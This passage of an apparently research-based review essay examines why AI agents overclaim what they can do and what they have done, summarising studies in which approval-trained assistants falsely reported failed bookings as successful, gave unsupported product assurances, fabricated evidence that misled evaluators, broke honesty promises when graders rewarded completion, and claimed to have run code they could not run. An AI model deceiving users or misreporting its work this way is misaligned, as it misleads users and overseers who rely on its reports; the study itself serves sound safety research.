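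The reward for admitting matters as much as detection. With a 20% chance of success, the required detection rate rises from 44% when an admission earns 0.3 to about 63% when it earns nothing, and to 94% when it earns −0.5. Raising the penalty for a detected failure from 1 to 3, with the admission reward still at 0.3, lowers the required rate to 22%. The satisfaction ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected imply a much worse case, because their participants rated even false answers above refusals. Agents don't have to do this calculation, because training updates will make claims more common if they earn more than admissions over many attempts.

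### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Perfect detection does not remove the problem if an admission scores no better than a failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing always gives a higher average score. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a model tries to repair real software and scores only if its repair passes the tests.

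"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 75% sure would average 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points by answering, the same as by abstaining. It should therefore answer only if it is more than 75% confident.

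A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how accuracy scores can discourage caution. It tested a consistency check in which four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. The check reduced the share of right answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a 1-point deduction for each wrong answer, the check raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52. Other versions of the questions offered 0.75 or 0.9 points for declining, which creates the same incentive as deducting 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. With those deductions, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

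Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores influence developers' choices of data, model designs and training methods. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't measure how much of the guessing in released models comes from this pressure. The evidence that rewarding abstention changes behavior is more direct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during outcome-checked training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

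The argument applies less directly to agents. A model that guesses the answer to a factual question is also claiming that the answer is right, but an agent can attempt a doubtful repair, get the point if the tests pass, and still report that it isn't sure the repair works. All-or-nothing grading therefore rewards attempting tasks that will probably fail, but does not by itself reward claiming that they succeeded.

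### How far training resembles a tender

Agents bid for tasks in some experiments, but bidding is only an analogy for ordinary preference training, and some parts of the analogy hold better than others.

| | Construction tender | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Who bids | Separate firms | Often several responses from one model |
| What the bid is | A price that the firm agrees to accept | A claim that commits the model to nothing |
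| Who chooses | A buyer, often bound to take the lowest price | A rater or reward model that judges the whole response |
| Who bears the loss | The firm, or the buyer if the firm renegotiates or leaves | The user, after training |
| What winning does | The firm gets the contract | Similar responses become more likely |

Two responses from the same model to the same request resemble bidders in a common-value auction. The task is about equally feasible for both, because the model has the same skills and lacks the same tool each time. If one response promises much more than the other, the difference is mostly noise, and picking the stronger claim exaggerates feasibility most when differences are noise. The resemblance is weaker for responses from two different models, since one model may really be better at the job.

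But responses from one model also share many of their errors. If the model has no information that the tool is missing, both responses will promise too much, and choosing between them will add little to the overclaim. In the earlier example, errors with a standard deviation of 10 points inflated the chosen claim by 5.6 points. If the errors in the two claims had a correlation of 0.8, the inflation would be only 2.5 points. The selection route is therefore weakest where a model consistently misjudges what it can do.

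An agent's claim that it can finish a task differs from a bid because nobody holds the agent to it. A contractor that bids 90 gives up the chance to charge 120, at least at first, but an agent gives up nothing by promising to handle every file instead of most of them. The agent is more like a contractor with no assets, which could afford to bid less than an equally skilled rival because it can walk away from a half-finished bridge. A claim to have finished comes after the work is over, so it is more like an invoice that the buyer pays without inspecting the bridge.

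Raters also have more discretion than a city that must accept the lowest price, and they reward real quality. Suppose they prefer the better of two migration plans 70% of the time when the claims are equal, and the stronger of two claims 60% of the time when the plans are equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, the better plan adds 0.85 to the log-odds of being preferred, and the stronger claim adds 0.41. If one response has the better plan and the other has the stronger claim, the better plan will win about 61% of the time. An honest response with the better plan would therefore usually win that comparison, but overclaiming is still rewarded, because a response with both the better plan and the inflated claim would usually beat either of them, and training can produce that combination.

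The largest difference is who suffers from a mistake. A firm that suffers the winner's curse loses money, so it has a reason to shade its next bid. In training, a response with an inflated claim wins approval and is penalized later only if the rater detects the failure. Whoever relied on the claim is disappointed instead, so selection by approval is closer to the optimizer's curse than to the winner's curse. Training has no natural counterpart to bid shading, because no later loss pushes claims back down.

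The reward model's errors fit the auction mathematics more closely than the agent's claims do. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimizing against an estimate of the true objective exploits the errors in that estimate, so the predicted value ends up above the true one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to picking the highest-scoring of several responses. Beyond what it calls the hacking threshold, stronger selection no longer improves true quality. A reward model may overrate inflated claims, but it may also overrate long answers and neat formatting.

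### Copying the winner

In a tender, a low bid wins one contract, and rival firms need not imitate it. In training, the winning behavior spreads. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that one can read from the text of a response, it states that

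change in the trait's average = covariance between the trait and w,

where w is the factor by which a training step multiplies each response's probability. Suppose half of an agent's responses claim success, and a step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the admissions by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of claims rises from 50% to 60%. The next step starts from 60%. Selective breeding is a better comparison than bidding here, because claims can grow stronger without any bidder that plans, learns from losses or wants to win.

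The training is also imprecise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods for updating a language model. The method compares the reward for a whole response with a baseline, such as the average reward, and makes the response more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Because the response gets a single reward, the method cannot separate the contributions of individual words. If a response contains good code and an exaggerated report and scores above the baseline, the update reinforces both.

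Outcome checks have little in common with a tender. An agent rewarded only when the tests pass is like a contractor paid only for a sound bridge, whatever it promised. But overclaiming could still spread under such checks. Soubki and colleagues show that a habit can spread without affecting the reward if it tends to occur in responses that earn one. They call this *trait hitchhiking*.

In their experiment, a small language model answered arithmetic questions that had four options and came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were correct at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were correct 25% of the time (the rate expected by chance) or less, the wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training.

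Confident reports could hitchhike in the same way if, among attempts at the same task, they accompany passing code more often than failing code. Training would then make such reports more common, including on tasks where the code fails. This resembles the rival account that Smyth and colleagues describe, in which training on easy tasks never separates doing the work from reporting it done. However, hitchhiking requires some attempts to fail, because methods that compare attempts at the same task provide no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward. Soubki and colleagues did not study reports of success, but a developer could look for the effect by checking whether, for each task, passing attempts end with a confident report more often than failing ones.

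## What happened when models were trained on approval

One training experiment repeats the same scenario. A user asks a booking assistant for three tickets to a Broadway show, and the assistant calls a booking tool, which returns a database error. The user sees the assistant's messages but not the tool call or the error. The assistant then writes its next message, which the user rates.

### The failed booking

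In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) generated 12,800 conversations of this kind, covering events, flights, hotels and restaurants. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already safety-trained. Another copy of the model played the user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10.

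After each batch of conversations, they labeled the top sixteenth by rating as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad. They then updated the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that needs these labels rather than compared pairs. The updated assistant held new conversations, and they repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to leave it out and falsely say that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it acted as if it had not yet tried to book, or raised doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Problematic behavior also rose significantly when Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2,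 including in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that training moves a model towards what raters approve, even when its earlier safety training discourages it. But Williams and colleagues built the other conditions for overclaiming into the experiment instead of testing them. The simulated users disliked bad news and could not check the outcome. The tool also failed every time, so training never rewarded the assistant for truthfully reporting success. A real traveler would eventually arrive at the hotel and find no reservation, but the simulated users gave their ratings before any such discovery. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether such behavior can emerge in plausible settings, not how common it is.

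The error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. This probably kept the assistant from offering to try again, which would have been one honest way to help.

### Attempts to prevent the lie

Williams and colleagues tried using a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. Its input included the tool calls, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

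With this filter, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about bookings, and the filter often failed to flag this. The assistant still didn't tell users about the error. Across their experiments, the researchers tried four versions of the filter, including one with more detailed principles and one that used the discarded conversations as bad examples, and none was clearly the best.

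Mixing ordinary safety data into the training helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores could conclude that the problem was solved.

The learned habits consistently carried over to related situations, and often to very different kinds of conversation. This supports the premise that a habit can spread beyond the training examples, although both the training and the tests used simulated users.

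A further experiment suggests that a model can also show such habits with only some users. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot with simulated users who described problems such as gambling. Only 2% of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. When the two kinds of user were equally common, it could learn to tell them apart by their favorite color alone. An agent trained on customers' ratings might similarly learn to report more success to customers who never check the code. The researchers did not test that, but averaging over all customers would make such overreporting hard to notice.

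### Claims about a product

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI shopping assistants before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In its 1,200 scenarios, a user wanted a certain feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the prices. The assistant had a table of product details, which the researchers changed to list the feature as present, absent or unknown for the cheapest product. Another language model classified what each response claimed.

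The table shows how often Llama-3-8b made each claim.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present: before → after | Said it was unknown: before → after | Said it was absent: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

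When the assistant had no information about the feature, it said so in 62% of cases before RLHF and in 10% afterwards. False assurances became very common even when the table showed that the product lacked the feature.

The odds that the assistant claimed the feature existed rose about 21-fold when its existence was unknown, 16-fold when it was absent and 6-fold when it was present. Because the odds rose more for false and unsupported claims than for true ones, the training did more than make the assistant uniformly more positive. In theory, even a modest preference among raters can produce increases this large if the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak.

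Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the facts. They estimated its internal belief from the probabilities it assigned to the options in a multiple-choice question, and compared this with what it told the user. Their *Bullshit Index* is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. An index near 0 means that assertions follow beliefs closely, or systematically reverse them as a consistent liar's would. An index near 1 means that they have little to do with beliefs.

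After RLHF, the model asserted far more claims that it considered unlikely. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had stopped being committed to reporting the truth more than it had lost track of it. If the same is true of agents, teaching them to estimate their chances more accurately would not be enough to stop them from overclaiming. But a multiple-choice question measures a model's beliefs only indirectly, and asking in a different way might give a different answer.

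These claims are about a product, not the assistant's own work, so they are neither feasibility claims nor completion claims. They resemble feasibility claims in that the customer has to decide before finding out whether the assurance is true. But the assistant often had the answer available, whereas an agent asked whether it can migrate a billing system has no table to consult. The agent's situation is therefore more like the "unknown" row, where false assurance was most common.

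### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had real people judge the outputs of two 7-billion-parameter models. One was trained to answer questions about long passages, and the other to write short programs. For each question, the first model chose between two options and argued for its choice.

The researchers trained the answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from different AI models. The other had learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of only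 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the code and write their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted: before → after | All judgments that were mistaken: before → after |
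|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They made an effort, using the full three minutes on each answer and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original.

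Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct output. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This comparison shows that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

The trained models won approval differently in the two tasks. The answering model fabricated more believable evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

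The answers are claims about a text. The programs come closer to completion claims, because submitting a program as a solution implies that it works, but the model wrote no report that could be true or false. Training changed the work itself, which became better at passing a weak check. So when an agent is trained on approval, raters who test its output may catch many failures at first and fewer as training goes on.

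### An early sign in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's confidence before and after this kind of training. OpenAI gave the model part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and compared the probability it assigned to each answer with how often the answer was right. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two, was 0.007 for the model trained only to predict text and 0.074 after further training that included RLHF.

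People often cite this as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident. It fits the finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, but here the probabilities were internal and no rater saw them. Training that maximizes a reward also tends to concentrate probability on one answer, which can damage calibration even if no rater likes confident language. The comparison concerns facts, so it isn't direct evidence about whether GPT-4 would misjudge its chance of finishing a task or misreport what it had done.

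### Learning what the grader wants

The booking assistant could learn its habit without any concept of a rater, because it only had to produce replies that happened to earn good ratings. A more capable model may infer that something is scoring it and tailor its replies to that scorer, whatever it is.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes *reward hacking* from *reward-seeking*. Reward hacking means taking actions that earn a high reward but that the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A model that could cheat on a test but doesn't, because it expects a grader to catch it, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

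An agent that overclaims out of simple habit would also do so on tasks that resemble its training. A reward-seeking agent's honesty would depend on what it believed the grader wanted, so it could report accurately in one setting and overclaim in another that looked much the same to its user.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test for this. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy reads that the grader in its training rewards one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy reads the reverse. Both then do ordinary coding tasks. If R is the share of programs written in a given style, the measure is

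R(grader prefers the style, leadership does not) − R(leadership prefers the style, grader does not).

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The two preferences have to conflict because, when documents in early trials described only one, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it correctly identified whom each one aimed to please.

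They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

In another test, the model had explicitly promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. This time the documents said either that the grader rewarded task completion and the leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

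| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Documents saying that the grader wanted completion therefore changed little, while documents saying that it wanted honesty prevented most of the broken promises. The model may already have been behaving as if completion were what counted. However, Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general, since both lowered the early copy's rate well below where it had started.

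An agent writing a report on unfinished work faces much the same choice as a model deciding whether to keep a promise to be honest, though breaking that promise isn't itself a claim that a task is feasible or complete. The result doesn't describe the o3 that the public used, which had received safety training.

The effect may not hold for every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the coding results with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was a training course project, and Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too limited to produce the effect, but the result suggests that training on checkable tasks doesn't necessarily make a model reward-seeking.

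### Why such a trait might spread

A preference for pleasing the grader has an advantage over narrower habits because it can earn rewards in every training environment. Suppose a training run has 100 steps, and each step multiplies the odds of any strategy that earned a reward by 1.1. A general strategy of working out what the grader wants could start out 1,000 times less common than a trick that works in only one environment and still overtake it, if the general strategy is rewarded at every step and the trick at only a few.

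With only one environment, both strategies grow by the same factor, and the general one stays 1,000 times rarer than the trick. If the 100 steps are spread over 20 environments, each trick gets five steps and grows by a factor of about 1.6. The general strategy benefits from all 100 steps and grows by a factor of nearly 14,000, so it ends up about nine times as common as the trick in any given environment.

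*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate from a very low starting point if training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training setups.

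Claiming success could be a strategy of this kind, since it would help on any task where the grader reads the agent's report but can't verify it. How far the strategy would spread depends on the mix of graders, which developers rarely publish. Neither work measured overclaims, so this is an inference from the theory.

### Why o3 claimed actions it had not taken

In 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested o3 shortly before its release and described the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model often claimed to have run code, which was impossible because it had no tool for doing so in these conversations. When users questioned the claim, it tended to defend it with further invented details. In one conversation, it said it had done the computation on a laptop, outside the chat.

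Transluce offered several possible causes but did not test which was right. Some apply to language models in general, such as training on human approval. A rater who cannot tell whether a model used a tool may reward it for saying it did. But Transluce found false claims of tool use more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models, which had also been through RLHF, so it looked for causes specific to reasoning models.

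One suggestion was that rewards for correct final answers give a model no reason to admit that it can't solve a problem. Pretending to run code might even help it reach the right answer on some training tasks. Another was that the model cannot see its own earlier reasoning, which the system discards between turns, so it may invent a plausible method when a user asks how it found a number.

The missing record of the model's reasoning could explain why it answers follow-up questions falsely, but not why it claims in its first reply to have run code. Researchers could test how many false claims are due to the missing record by letting the model keep its reasoning and counting how many remain.

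When OpenAI announced GPT-5 a few months later, it said that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task, or to be overconfident, because this earns a high reward in training. This agrees with Transluce's suggestion that the reward is at fault, and OpenAI knows far more than Transluce does about how o3 was trained. But OpenAI's statement was brief and didn't specify whether the reward came from people, from models standing in for them, or from automatic checks. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not do a task, which suggests that the company took the explanation seriously.

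### People or automated graders

The comparison between o3 and the GPT models points to a rival explanation for overclaiming by agents. On this view, agents overclaim mainly because developers train them on hard tasks with automated graders that can't fully check the work, and the agents learn to produce whatever those graders accept. People's preference for confident claims would then not be the main cause.

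An experiment at Anthropic supports this. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. At first they rewarded each investigation separately, using either a score for how concerning the findings were or a simple reward for uncovering a behavior they had planted. The auditor learned to overclaim about its completed work, manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it had not established, even though no human preference was involved.

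Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same target than when it scored them one at a time. This is some evidence against the idea that comparisons encourage overclaiming. The comparisons were more robust, probably because the judge could set a thorough investigation beside a superficial one. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing to find, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms.

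The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues also fits the rival explanation, because its training reward came from an automatic test. The work on o3 by Højmark and colleagues fits it too, although their documents changed what the model believed about its grader, not the grader itself.

The experiments on user satisfaction show that training on human-like approval can be enough to encourage overclaiming. Liang and colleagues trained directly for such approval, and the users whom Williams and colleagues simulated wanted good news. The strongest evidence that real people's approval can have this effect is the Chatbot Arena result, in which a reward based on ordinary users' preferences made wrong answers more convincing. But all of these experiments used fairly small models and short tasks, so they don't show how much of a large commercial agent's overclaiming comes from training on approval.

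The two explanations also overlap. A language model that grades an agent by reading its final report can have an approval gap just as a human rater can, so the argument about preference training applies to it with little change. If overclaiming came mainly from training graded by unit tests that ignore the report, it would need another explanation, such as trait hitchhiking.

Automated grading on hard-to-check tasks seems more likely to be the main cause of false completion claims in today's agents, because Transluce saw invented actions much more often in reasoning models than in GPT models. That evidence is indirect, since the two kinds of model differ in several ways. A direct test would train copies of one agent on the same tasks with different rewards. People would compare one copy's reports, a language model would score another's reports, and a complete outcome check would score a third's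 work. Researchers would then count each copy's false reports on a separate set of tasks.

Training may affect feasibility claims differently from other claims. A grader that scores an agent's finished work has little reason to look at what the agent promised beforehand, but a person comparing two replies to a request often sees only a promise. If preference training alone inflates any kind of claim, it is most likely to inflate promises, but none of these training experiments measured them.

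## Whether models can predict their own success

Several research groups have asked models to state their probability of success at a task, the most checkable form of feasibility claim, and then had them attempt the task. The results show how much models overestimate their ability, but provide much less evidence about which part of training causes this.

### Estimates before the work

Barkan and colleagues first asked models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks in a single attempt. Separately, they had each model write the programs. The researchers warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, which should have encouraged caution.

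Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and also appeared to be better at predicting which tasks they would solve, although most of them were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such improvement with capability.

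Models that normally reason before answering had to answer immediately. Otherwise they could have solved the whole task in their hidden reasoning and then reported the result as a forecast.

### Nine contracts

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost the model $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success on each contract before accepting or declining it. It could still see its earlier decisions, programs and results, so it could learn from them.

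The researchers used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They arranged these in all 512 possible orders of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, and ran one trial for each. (They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later.) Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, and

average profit per contract = 0.5 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

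A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines every contract. A model that predicts its own success perfectly earns $0.50 per contract. Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones, for an average profit of $0.05 per contract. If it becomes more cautious and accepts 62% of the solvable contracts and 38% of the unsolvable ones, its profit rises to $0.12, even though it is about as good as before at telling the two apart.

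Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in this way. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, and its profits rose although its discrimination did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned roughly nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most from experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50%. The models' instructions described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence.

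### Decisions that fit the estimates

A model could also lose money by ignoring its own estimates. Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above a threshold and declined them when it was below, allowing the threshold to vary with the model's profit so far. Nearly all decisions fit this pattern.

They then used the thresholds to work out how each model valued gains and losses. At the threshold probability p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so

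p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the model's profit so far and u(w) is the value it places on that profit. A model that cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50%. If a model with no profit yet requires a 70% chance, the equation implies that losing a dollar counts 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which helps explain why a small drop in stated confidence could lead to many more refusals.

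Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they estimated, and that the estimates were the problem. The evidence for rationality is weaker than it sounds. A model that accepts 95% of contracts will fit a threshold of zero at least 95% of the time. The equation also makes u rise with profit for any thresholds between 0 and 1, so the observed rise is not separate evidence of rationality. Each model also wrote its probability just before its decision, in the same reply, so the decision may just have followed from that number.

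The thresholds also don't show whether the models treated their own estimates as accurate. A model that takes an even bet only when it states at least a 70% chance of success may be risk-averse, or it may be acting as if its real chance is lower than it stated. This data can't distinguish the two. But models such as GPT-4.1, which kept accepting too many contracts, were overconfident in their decisions as well as in their stated estimates.

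### Estimates during and after the work

An agent's forecast might improve as it learns more about the task. Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 software repairs, each with a limit of 70 tool calls. They asked for an estimate after every call and again after the agent submitted its repair.

The Claude Sonnet models had learned well from completed failures, but they were poor at noticing a failure in progress, and all of them became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which made them better at telling successes from failures. Then it rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and they became worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling them apart, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models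 did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues studied harder repairs in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). They adapted the "probability that I know", a measure Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022 to test whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. In the new version, the model estimates the probability that an agent built on the same model will succeed at a whole task.

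The estimates came from fresh copies of the model that did the work. One copy saw the task and could read the code but not run it. Others saw the work when it was a quarter, half or three quarters done, and another reviewed the finished repair. A final reviewer was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimates for 100 tasks.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
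|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter done | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Half done | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters done | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Real success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

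Estimates fell during the work about as much for repairs that succeeded as for repairs that failed, so the drop doesn't show growing realism. Claude's estimate fell below its real success rate. Confidence returned when a reviewer saw the finished repair. A code change that looks complete seems more reassuring than a record of how the agent produced it.

In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The copy of the agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, noting that the agent would have to know an exact setting name without being able to look it up. The reviewer found the logic of the finished change sound and estimated 82%, but the change failed.

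All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 against 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, and several of the scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. Asking the models to look for bugs improved calibration in all three. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, which corrected the average but didn't help identify the failures. Claude's fell by 16 points for bad repairs and 8 for good ones, which would help identify failures if the difference held up in a larger sample.

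### Agents that bid

Stated probabilities matter more when they determine which model gets the work. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to forecast their success on 93 software repairs and how much text they would need to process. The researchers then converted these forecasts into bids in simulated auctions.

| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
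|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models solved similar shares of the tasks, but their stated chances of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Only Gemini overestimated its success, while GPT-5.2 underestimated its own by 17 points.

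Some of this underconfidence may come from the wording of the question. It covered success "in one attempt" and didn't specify which tools would be available, while the success rates come from a setup in which the models could run tests and revise their work. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37 in that setup but only 24 in a more limited one, even with a second attempt. A forecast of 63% is too low for the first setup and probably too high for the second.

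The models did not choose their own bids. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the price at which a model would break even by its own estimates, given that a failure cost it $2:

bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p,

where p is the stated chance of success and the token cost is what the model expects to spend on computing. Suppose that cost is $0.02. A model that states a 93% chance bids (0.02 + 0.14)/0.93, or about $0.17.

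In each auction, a single model bid against a maximum price that a computer drew at random between $0 and $1. The model won if its bid was no higher, and it then received the drawn price if it succeeded at the task. Gemini therefore won 84.6% of its auctions against random prices, not against the other five models.

| Stated chance | Bid | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | $0.17 | 83% |
| 81% | $0.49 | 51% |
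| 63% | $1.21 | None |

A model that always reported 63% confidence would never win, because its bid would exceed the highest possible price. GPT-5.2 won occasionally because it was more confident about some tasks than others, but too little confidence made it miss nearly all the profit available to it in this test.

Gemini's reported profit of $0.30 per task is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty. By the same arithmetic, a bidder that stated 93% for every task and succeeded 80.6% of the time would earn only about $0.05 per task. Gemini could have earned more by bidding high on the tasks it was going to fail, but its forecasts were worse than stating the average success rate every time. The profit ranking may therefore be unreliable.

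Overconfidence also cost little here because the tasks were fairly easy. If Gemini had bid this way on the repairs that Kaddour and colleagues used, where it predicted a 99% chance of success and succeeded 22% of the time, it would have lost about $1.40 per task.

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including its success rate and how over- or underconfident it had been. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. Yet average profit barely changed, from $0.085 to $0.082. The summary made the estimates more accurate on average, but the models still didn't predict well enough which tasks they would fail.

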